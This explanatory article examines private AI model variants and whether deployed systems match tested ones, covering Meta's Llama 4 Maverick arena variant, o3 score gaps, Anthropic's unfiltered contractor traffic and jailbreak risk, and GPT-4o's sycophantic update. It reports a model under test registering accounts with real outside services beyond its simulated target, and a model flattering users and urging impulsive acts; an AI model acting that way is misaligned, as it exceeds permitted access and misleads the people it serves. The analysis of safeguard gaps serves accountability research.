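# Private AI model variants for insiders and favoured clients, and whether the system deployed is the system tested

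## What a private model variant is

A private model variant is a version of an AI model that only a chosen group can use, such as the developer's own staff, a government, or companies that have passed a vetting process. Companies that build large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, run many versions of their models, and the public can use only some of them. The others may be more capable, lack some of the public version's safeguards, or exist only for a test.

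Nobody has publicly confirmed that any company keeps a secret model for its executives. The documented cases mostly involve versions that companies disclosed, sometimes late, and tests that turned out to have been run on a different version from the one in use. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, appears in many of these cases, partly because it publishes more about its internal models.

### From one set of weights to many systems

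Training a language model produces its weights, the numbers (usually many billions of them) that make up the model. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Different fine-tuning produces different versions, such as a helpful-only model, which follows instructions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and a model that has that training. Anthropic tested several snapshots (saved copies of the weights) of each kind while developing Claude Opus 4.6, according to that model's system card, the developer's published account of its tests and their results. All those snapshots came before the version that customers eventually used.

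A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. The easiest way is through the system prompt, a block of hidden instructions placed before the user's words. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests once the system prompt contained a refusal policy. It gives separate results for the website and for the API, which programmers use to send requests to a model directly.

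Classifiers, a further layer, are separate AI filters that check requests or answers and can block or redirect them. Redirection needs routing, the mechanism that decides which model handles a request. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 flag a question about hacking, an older model answers it, and Anthropic tells the user. Model substitution means serving a different model from the one named to the user.

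A model's behaviour also depends on its harness, the software that lets it use tools, keep notes and retry after a mistake. When the source code of Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code leaked in March 2026, Fortune (2026) explained that the model's weights had not leaked, but that some of the product's abilities and guardrails came from the leaked harness. Usage limits affect performance too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens.

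Very small changes can be enough to create a variant. In March and April 2026, Claude Code's users complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) attributes this to three changes, none of them to the model's weights. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt asking for at most 25 words between tool calls. On one evaluation, the prompt change lowered two models' scores by 3%. The changes did not affect programmers who used the same models through the API. Anthropic did not reproduce the faults at first in its own use and tests, partly because of an experiment running only on its internal servers. The company has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public build.

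The weights, instructions, filters, tools and routing together make up the deployed system. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, express the relation as a function:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

Here *B* is the behaviour users see, *M* the weights, *S* the scaffolding (prompts, memory, tools and interface) and *C* the context, meaning who the users are, what they are doing and who oversees them. Their example is a pair of medical assistants with identical weights. When asked about a drug interaction, one returns the model's first reply, while the other must ask about medical history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. A test of *M* alone cannot distinguish the two, so it cannot show how either behaves unless *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference.

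The effect of scaffolds on safety scores varies by scaffold and by model. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models through four safety benchmarks, both bare and inside three kinds of scaffold, producing 60,112 scored results. Two of the scaffolds shifted the pooled safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task among several calls to the model and merges the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points, though much of that drop is a measurement artefact, because the splitting removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. No standard correction could convert a bare model's score into the score of a finished product, and Gringras concludes that each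 configuration needs its own test.

### What differs, who holds it, who knows

A model variant is a version of a model that differs from another in its weights, instructions, safeguards or permitted tools. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, includes several kinds. It is a trusted access programme, meaning that vetted organisations get a version with some safeguards removed. As OpenAI described it in late November 2026, ordinary customers and customers approved for the top tier could both use GPT-6.2 Astra, but only approved customers could use it with reduced refusals, and only after switching them on for the request, so one person could move between two variants. The programme also includes GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that requires separate approval.

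Differences in permitted tools are most apparent in the systems companies use internally. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that an internal system can have permissions no outside customer would get, such as writing to experimental code or launching the training of another model. Staff may also be able to rewrite its system prompt.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for research, coding or other work. Researchers disagree about how broadly to define the term. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) applies it only to systems that nobody outside the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or generating training data, even if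 the public can use it too. The broader definition is more useful here, since staff may run a public model with different permissions.

Within a company, a private variant might be available to everyone, to certain teams, or to a few leaders, and in the extreme case to the chief executive alone. Stix and colleagues describe these as possibilities and had little public information about actual practice. Outside the company, those with access include paying clients, governments and evaluators. A government can be both a customer and a tester. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers to attack.

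People can know about a variant without having access to it. Anyone can read about Daybreak's restricted tiers, but few can use them. Other variants are visible only to an auditor. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to their most capable internal models. The companies could redact non-public information about themselves, and any of them could have dropped out of the pilot without the public knowing. A regulator may have more information, or just different information. California's law on frontier AI, for example, requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them.

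A private variant is undisclosed if the developer has not revealed that it exists or that it differs from the public version. For example, customers may know a product well but not know that the staff's copy runs without its filters. It is nearly impossible for outsiders to count such variants because, as Kwon and Casper observe, internal use produces none of the customer complaints, press reviews or independent research that a public product attracts. The lack of a confirmed secret model for executives is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

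### Why developers keep private versions

Most private variants have ordinary explanations. A model has to exist before anyone can test it, so every public model starts out private. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that this period often lasts weeks or months, and that it lasted six weeks or more for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it in 2023.

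Safety researchers need model variants that refuse less, because a tester can't measure a model's skill at cyberattacks if it refuses to help with them. OpenAI lets outside evaluators test models with lowered safeguards, according to an account it published after some of those tests went wrong (OpenAI, 2026). These variants carry some risk themselves. In July 2026, AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking classifiers off and its internet connection on, and the model registered accounts with real outside services while trying to break into a simulated network.

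Specialised work supplies another reason. A security team that takes malware apart for a living will trip a cautious filter all day long.

Developers also hold back capabilities that they consider too dangerous for general release. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to favour defenders in cybersecurity, sets out a scale that runs from promoting access for low-risk capabilities, through managed access, to "deny by default", under which only a select few defenders get access. The argument for giving any defenders access is that attackers may steal a model, build their own or use open models that are not far behind, and defenders without comparable tools would then be worse off than before. Fewer defenders benefit as access becomes more restricted. The most extreme version of the policy limits the capability to the developer and governments.

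A company may withhold a model for commercial advantage as well as out of caution. Stix and colleagues argue that a company whose model could do the work of AI researchers might gain more by keeping it than by selling it, and might not want competitors to have it. Outsiders cannot easily tell which motive led a company to withhold a model.

### Unequal power and broken evidence

Private variants raise two problems, and remedies for one often do nothing for the other.

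One risk of private variants is unequal power, with a few people holding abilities that others lack or do not know about. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that employees could misuse a powerful internal model for their own ends, and that testing before public release does not prevent this if staff are already using the model. Secrecy makes the problem worse. METR gives the example of an image generator without safeguards, whose photorealistic fakes more easily fool people who do not know such a tool exists and so have not learned to distrust pictures. Even when restrictions are announced openly, the developer still decides who gets access, and others have to wait. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that by June 2026 organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and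 that more than 200 companies and governments had just received it.

The other problem is broken evidence, where a developer offers a test of one version as evidence about another. This can happen even when nobody has privileged access. For its o1 model, OpenAI published results from dangerous-capability tests on an earlier, weaker checkpoint, which Zvi Mowshowitz criticised in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. Customers all got the same o1, but it was not the version that produced those results. Conversely, a company could publish flawless tests of every version it runs and still keep the strongest for itself.

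Suppose a company tests and sells its model, Alder, with filters on, while its staff use the same weights with the filters off. In a test of 100 hacking tasks, the filters stop 90, and Alder completes 8 of the 10 that get through. This result applies to the version the company sells, but it doesn't show how many of the 100 tasks the staff version could complete.

| Test result, filters on | Customers' version, filters on | Staff version, filters off |
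|---|---|---|
| Filters stopped 90 of 100 hacking tasks | Carries over to similar requests, until someone changes the filters | Does not carry over |
| Alder completed 8 of 100 hacking tasks | Carries over to users with similar skill and budget; a determined attacker may get more | Gives a lower bound: the figure could be anything from 8 to 98 |
| Alder completed 70 of 100 ordinary coding tasks, and no filter intervened | Carries over | Carries over if staff use the same instructions, tools and limits |
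| Alder kept to its permissions in 200 simulated office tasks | Carries over to similar office work | Weak evidence, if staff let it loose on company servers that the test left out |

The range in the second row follows from the counts. Alder failed 2 of the 10 tasks that reached it, and the filters blocked the other 90, so without filters it would complete between 8 and 98 on the same attempts. Even a test with the filters off might understate its abilities, because the training to refuse is still in the weights. To avoid that, the company would need to test a helpful-only version.

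Suppose the company does run the hacking tasks on the staff version, and Alder completes 60. That result indicates roughly what a customer with the same tools and budget could achieve after getting past the filters, but not how hard it would be to get past them. In its guidance to evaluators, OpenAI separates claims about capability from claims about safeguards, and asks evaluators to state which model, tools, safeguards and budget they tested. If the company published both sets of results, Alder's buyers would know what they had bought, but staff would still have a version that completes 60 hacking tasks, compared with 8 for the customers' version.

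## Llama 4 Maverick: the version tested was not the version released

On 5 April 2025, Meta released two language models, Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick, and put their weights online for anyone to download. Meta's launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), claimed a "best-in-class performance to cost ratio" for Maverick. In the same sentence, it gave a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" on LMArena, a website that ranks models by public vote.

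The score put Maverick second in the ranking, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and above OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then noticed small print in Meta's own documentation, which described the version on LMArena as "optimized for conversationality", and that this version was different from the one people could download.

Two days after the launch, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied to his blog, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena released more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head votes, promised to rank the downloadable version as well, and began rewriting its policy.

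Meta did not dispute the difference. A spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments "with all types of custom variants" and that this one "also performs well on LMArena". Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained its models on benchmark questions. He said users were reporting uneven quality because some services had not finished setting up the models. That might explain some bad answers from the downloadable model, but it does not explain why Meta advertised another version's score.

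The battles LMArena released showed that the customisation had led the experimental version to write long, heavily formatted answers with plenty of emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With LMArena's "style control" setting switched on, which adjusts for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth. By 12 April the downloadable version was ranked separately, in 32nd place.

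That rank makes the released model look worse than it was, although Meta did advertise it with a different model's score. Score differences between neighbouring models were often tiny, and the same ranking put the older Qwen 2.5 above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Llama 4 Maverick*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, ranks the downloadable version 15th of 101 models at its release, using an index based on benchmark results instead of votes.

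### How votes become a score

A visitor to the arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the group LMSYS launched the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena; it later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

Counting each model's wins would reward those that happened to meet weak opponents. The arena instead fits a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in sports and online games. It gives every model a score *s* and assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

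$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(s_B - s_A)/400}}$$

The software then finds the scores that best fit all the votes. People often call these Elo scores, after the chess rating system the arena first used. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 20-point lead only about 53%.

Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes. If a model faces opponents of similar strength and ties are ignored, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, or about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000.

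### Testing many variants and publishing one

Maverick's experimental version was one of many variants tested on the arena. Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies had been testing batches of private variants there and publishing only the score of the one they chose. The study drew on about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. To find the private variants, the researchers scraped about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and looked at how the unnamed models identified themselves.

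"The Leaderboard Illusion" counted 27 private variants from Meta on LMArena in March alone, the month before Llama 4 came out. The total was 43 with the arena's separate ranking for image understanding. Google had 10 on the main ranking, and academic laboratories had none. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes competing models, and they began the study because they thought the arena was showing Cohere's model to too few voters. LMArena has disputed much of the paper, but its published list of errors does not include the count of Meta's variants.

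A company can raise its published score by testing many variants, even if none is better than the others. Suppose it submits 27 equally good variants, each with a true score of 1400 and a standard error of 10 points, and publishes only the highest result. Some variants will score above 1400 by luck and some below. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the published score will be about 1420, 20 points above the variant's true score.

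| Equally good variants tested | Expected gain from luck, 1,200 votes each | Expected gain from luck, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 22 | 14 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten or so variants, and more votes shrink it.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the arena itself by submitting the same Cohere model twice, under two names, without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models or versions in between. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that the scores' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, because if the margins are the usual 95% intervals, the gap is only about 1.1 times its standard error. But a company that can see both scores can exploit that noise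 by publishing the higher one.

The study's simulated estimates of the gain are less reliable. Its summary gives about 100 points for 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points for 20. They cannot both be right, because testing more variants cannot lower the expected maximum. LMArena objected that the plot behind the 100-point figure only drew random numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. LMArena's own simulation, which started from real arena data, found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The simple calculation in the table gives 14, so 11 is a plausible gain from luck alone.

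LMArena also points out that the gain from luck shrinks if the winning variant goes on collecting votes after release, because the new votes will centre on its true score. In the example with 27 variants, adding 2,000 new votes to the original 1,200 would cut the expected gain from 20 points to 7.5.

### Why real variants can gain more

Companies do not usually test identical copies. They finish training with several candidates that are good at different things, and those candidates have different true scores. Say the true scores of the 27 variants vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, on top of the 10-point standard error. The spread of observed scores is then

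$$\sqrt{20^2 + 10^2} \approx 22 \text{ points}$$

and the best of 27 will come out about 45 points above the average variant. Of those, about 36 are a real difference in how much voters like the model, and 9 are luck. The researchers saw something like this when they submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model. These scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of a little over two standard errors, with nine models in between.

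LMArena sees no problem with the real part of the gain. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is a fair point if voters reward what users need, but it is weaker if they also reward emoji and length, because a company with 27 attempts can then search for the style that wins votes. Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so outsiders do not know how much Meta gained by choosing among them, or even whether the experimental Maverick was one of the 27.

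New votes can correct a score that was inflated by luck, but they would not have corrected Maverick's, because they would have gone to the experimental version and confirmed that voters liked it. Correcting the score required testing the model that people could download.

Private testing also gives companies data. Those that serve their own models to the arena can keep the prompts the models receive, which are useful for training. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues raised the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. It is still a good reason to suspect that the data help.

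Who could get these advantages is also in dispute. LMArena says that any company may test as many variants as its systems can handle, that larger laboratories submit more because they build more, and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. It also says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. The version that LMSYS (2024) updated that May describes anonymous testing of unreleased models but does not mention testing many variants at once, so a small laboratory could have read it without realising that 27 attempts were possible. LMArena did not promise to make this clear until after the study appeared.

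*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) asks for a simpler remedy, a footnote beside each top model stating how many variants the company had tested and what the others scored. Readers could then apply the table above, or at least know to discount the model's score.

### OpenAI's o3 as a comparison

A few months before Maverick, OpenAI had also announced scores for a version it did not go on to sell. In December 2024 it previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. One of the tests was ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7% within its normal spending limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

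OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and The Decoder reports that it scored 41% on the same test at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI told ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, that the released o3 was a different model from the one ARC Prize had tested in December. For example, the released model accepted images, whereas the preview handled only text.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in December that o3 could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. That score required "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing for each answer. Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. Epoch noted that its test set-up probably differed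 from OpenAI's and that it had used a newer edition of the problems. Because the model, the amount of computing and the test all changed, nobody can say how much of the 15-point gap was due to each.

| | Version behind the headline score | Version the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena rank | 2nd | 32nd |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 76% (low computing), 88% (high) | 41% (low), 53% (medium) |
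| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |

The two companies' conduct differed in ways that affected how readers could use the scores. Nobody could buy o3 in December 2024, so its scores described a research preview, and Chen mentioned the unusual computing budget when he gave the number. By the time customers could choose o3, OpenAI had confirmed that the released model differed from the one tested, and ARC Prize had put a notice on its original post. Meta published its score on the day people could download Maverick, when they were deciding whether to use it. The o3 score could still mislead, because ARC Prize's December post called the tested system simply "o3", and anyone who remembered only the name and the number would have expected too much of the product.

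### The word "experimental"

Meta's defence is that it labelled the version. The announcement called it experimental, its name on LMArena included "Experimental", and the documentation mentioned the tuning for conversation. The Verge concluded that Meta had not explicitly broken LMArena's rules, and the 2024 policy contains no clause requiring the tested version to match the released one. But the policy does limit the public ranking to models that outsiders can download or use as a service, a condition the experimental Maverick seems to have failed. LMArena knew which model it was serving and ranked it anyway, so it shares some of the blame.

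heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* grants that Meta named the version correctly, but objects that Meta gave no notice that the result did not apply to the freely available model. This is the stronger argument. "Experimental" can describe an early build of the released model, an optional chat mode or a separate model that nobody else will get, and a reader needs to know which. The announcement also made the wrong reading easy. A performance-to-cost ratio is useful only if both halves belong to the same product, and Meta supported its claim about Maverick's ratio with the performance of a version that customers could not obtain. Willison, who admitted to The Verge that he had missed the small print, called the score "completely worthless to me" for that reason.

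The experimental Maverick was a private variant. Meta disclosed that it existed but did not say clearly that it differed from the public model. One more sentence saying that the downloadable model was different and had no LMArena score yet would have been enough.

### What the arena requires now

A repeat would break Arena's current rules. Under *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company that wants a ranking at launch based on pre-release votes must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks. It must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test again. The company must keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days.

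Arena deals with lucky scores separately. Since 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, it has marked a score as preliminary if the votes came from anonymous testing, and the mark stays until enough new votes arrive after release. Many entries now also include the model's reasoning setting, and a few name the harness, as in "gpt-5.5-xhigh (codex-harness)". These additions help readers match a score to a product. The word "experimental", which in Maverick's case meant a version the public could not get, still appears in model names. In March 2026 Arena ranked amazon-nova-experimental-chat-26-02-10, under rules that admit only models that are publicly available or about to be.

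Companies may still test several variants before release, and the rules do not require them or Arena to publish the number of variants or the scores of the unreleased ones. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three variants at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. The 30 April version of Arena's rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed a company to choose a system prompt when Arena tested its public model. The current text omits that sentence but does not forbid the practice, so the tested model could have the same weights as the released one but a different system prompt.

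The written confirmation also depends on the company's honesty, unless someone statistically compares the two versions' answers. It covers only the model as released. The rules require 30 days of access but do not prohibit changing the model behind the same name after the votes have been collected.

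## Safeguards and models that changed after evaluation

Even when a developer tests the exact model it releases, the published results may not describe what people use, because the developer may update the model later or some people may reach it by a route that skips the filters. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a large case of skipped filters in its second risk report, a periodic published assessment of the catastrophic risk from all its models. Between May 2025 and April 2026, its classifiers against biological and chemical weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to its models through those platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

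### The human feedback gap

Paid contractors use human feedback platforms to talk to a model so that its developer can improve it. A contractor might compare two answers and pick the better one, or red-team the model by trying to make it misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the work as preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Outside vendors vet the contractors.

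The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) traces the gap to a flag, or software setting, that Anthropic meant only for internal use. Traffic from the platforms carried this flag, which stopped the classifiers from blocking or logging anything. Conversations that should have raised an alarm therefore never reached reviewers, who could not tell whether any of the 50,000 people using the unfiltered model had asked about weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document, argues that the lost logging makes this a serious failure whatever the contractors did with their access.

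How Anthropic noticed is less clear. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw in the same platforms to get an API key. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Investigating that report may have led staff to the missing classifiers, but this is a guess.

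Anthropic wrote that many of the vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for the threat that someone with basic technical training makes a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate fixed answers. A model whose classifier is switched off still has its training to refuse, but Anthropic had acknowledged in its *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, that widely known jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards) get around this training in most current models.

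### What the later review could find

Anthropic still had transcripts from the affected period, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message that people had sent and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teamers. Employees reviewed the remaining 62, along with a random sample of 30 from the red-teamers. None of these showed clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses.

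This is decent evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker against a single careful attacker. A red-teamer has a ready excuse for asking about pathogens, and Anthropic named red-teaming as a job that would have given an attacker access. Staff read only 30 of the roughly 378 flagged transcripts from that group. If 34 of the 378 had been bad, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about one time in twenty. The review also depended on what people asked, and one threat Anthropic listed in February was a person who asks innocent-looking questions and uses the answers for a weapon.

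Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. That reason relies on an assumption from February that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Zvi Mowshowitz doubts this assumption in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), because an attacker might be stuck on only one or two problems that a single conversation might solve. Anthropic had admitted this uncertainty in February and offered the fallback argument that the classifiers would aim to block short conversations too, but the human feedback platforms had nothing in place to block them.

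### Why February's tests missed it

The gap had been open for nine months when Anthropic published the February report. The company rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Much of its evidence concerned jailbreaks, because Anthropic had named publicly available ones as the most important threat when it introduced the classifiers in May 2025. In a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws, more than 100 hackers a month tried to get answers to eight harmful biology questions past the classifiers. A hacker could earn up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak that worked across the whole subject. Anthropic also sent identical test prompts through its own service and through Amazon's and Google's clouds to check that all three blocked the same content.

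Those tests covered the routes that customers use, but the contractors reached the models by another route. In August, Anthropic wrote that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. The August report also raised a separate rating, for harm from misaligned models, from very low to low. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that this second change followed incidents in cybersecurity.

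The February count of people with unfiltered access was also far too low, because about five times as many people had an exemption from the classifiers by accident. Apart from a government product, Anthropic had mentioned a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions and "a few hundred total users" elsewhere. It vetted exemptions by hand, and in November 2025 it had begun granting them to individual employees instead of whole organisations.

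Anthropic had said in a footnote that if the classifiers went down and harmful queries got answers, it would consider this "somewhat akin to (although worse than)" a period when a universal jailbreak was available. It had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, but the equivalent period for the contractors lasted eleven months.

An attacker needs only one route. Suppose the classifiers on the public product give him a 1% chance of success, and he has a 20% chance of getting a job with a vendor. Trying both gives him an overall chance of 20.8%. Making the public classifiers ten times better would lower it only to 20.1%. Better results from the bug bounty would therefore be very weak evidence of how safe the weights were from him.

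Anthropic now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", and Mowshowitz agrees that this is the main worry. Staff and outside testers also use models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### GPT-4o: new weights under an old name

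In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on 25 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

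OpenAI's update did well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy, so retesting the model did not measure what had changed most. OpenAI later suspected that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

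OpenAI admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, and that its release notes had lacked detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch.

### ChatGPT's routing

A developer can also change which model answers a user without altering the models themselves. OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, users who had picked GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that OpenAI had started testing the system. It switched models one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked.

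OpenAI had therefore told users about the plan, but not when it started. Unlike users of Claude Fable 5, they learned of a particular switch only if they asked. This was model substitution, though disclosed in general terms. It also limited what outside tests could establish, because a researcher who sent distressed users' messages to GPT-4o through the API would have tested a model that some ChatGPT users no longer reached when they were distressed.

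### Error, routine update or concealment

All three can look the same from outside, because in each case the product behaves differently from the one in the published tests. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the developer intended the change, when its staff learned of the consequences, and what it then told people.

Developers routinely update deployed systems. Anthropic wrote in February that it had repeatedly changed its classifiers to make them more robust and to reduce costs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announces one such change. The company had released the model with a very broad biology classifier, then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless work. The update was intentional and public, but tests of the old classifier don't show how well the new one works.

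The human feedback gap looks like an error. The flag had another purpose, Anthropic had little to gain from leaving contractors unfiltered, and it corrected its own published rating. However, outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's account. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, can request an external review of the risk reports but had not done so for this one. A copy of the flag's history, showing when staff changed it and when they first noticed the problem, would help outsiders check the account. If messages showed that staff knew of the gap in February and left it out of the report, that would be concealment.

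Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August report, about four months after the gap ended. The report was on schedule, since the company had said it would publish risk reports every three to six months. But until then, anyone relying on February's "very low" risk assessment could not have known that the company had overlooked 50,000 people.

OpenAI's cases are easier to classify. OpenAI intended the GPT-4o update but not its flattery, and explained both within about a week. It also intended the routing and had described it beforehand, though not clearly enough. ChatGPT would also name the model on request, which counts against concealment. If OpenAI had instructed it to answer "GPT-4o" regardless of which model was responding, the same routing would have been deceptive.

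### When a change calls for new tests

The size of a change is a poor guide to whether an evaluation still holds, since one flag removed an entire safeguard. A more useful test is whether the change could reverse the decision that the evaluation supported, which depends partly on how close the original result was to the threshold.

In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25%, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic's threshold for requiring its stronger safeguards was 2.8 times, or 70%. The margin of error was 13 points, so Opus 4 could already have been over the threshold, and even a small improvement in its biology skills might have mattered. Participants with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, plus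 or minus 11 points, so minor changes were less likely to take that model over the threshold.

An old result can also justify caution about a new model. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for the later Claude Opus 4.6. It required the stronger safeguards for any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and kept the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need those safeguards. The same reasoning can't justify omitting a safeguard, because a weaker model's result can't show that a stronger model is safe without it.

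Different changes affect different evidence:

| What changes | Tests of the model's abilities | Tests of its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Repeat | Repeat |
| A classifier | Still valid if testers ran them without classifiers | Repeat |
| The system prompt | Check a sample | Repeat those that depend on the model refusing |
| Who can use the model without filters | Still valid | Still valid for filtered users, but the overall risk needs a new estimate |
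| Which model answers | Still valid for each model | Test how well the router chooses |

Repeating old tests may not be enough, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Developers who change the training signal also need to test for any behaviour the new signal might reward.

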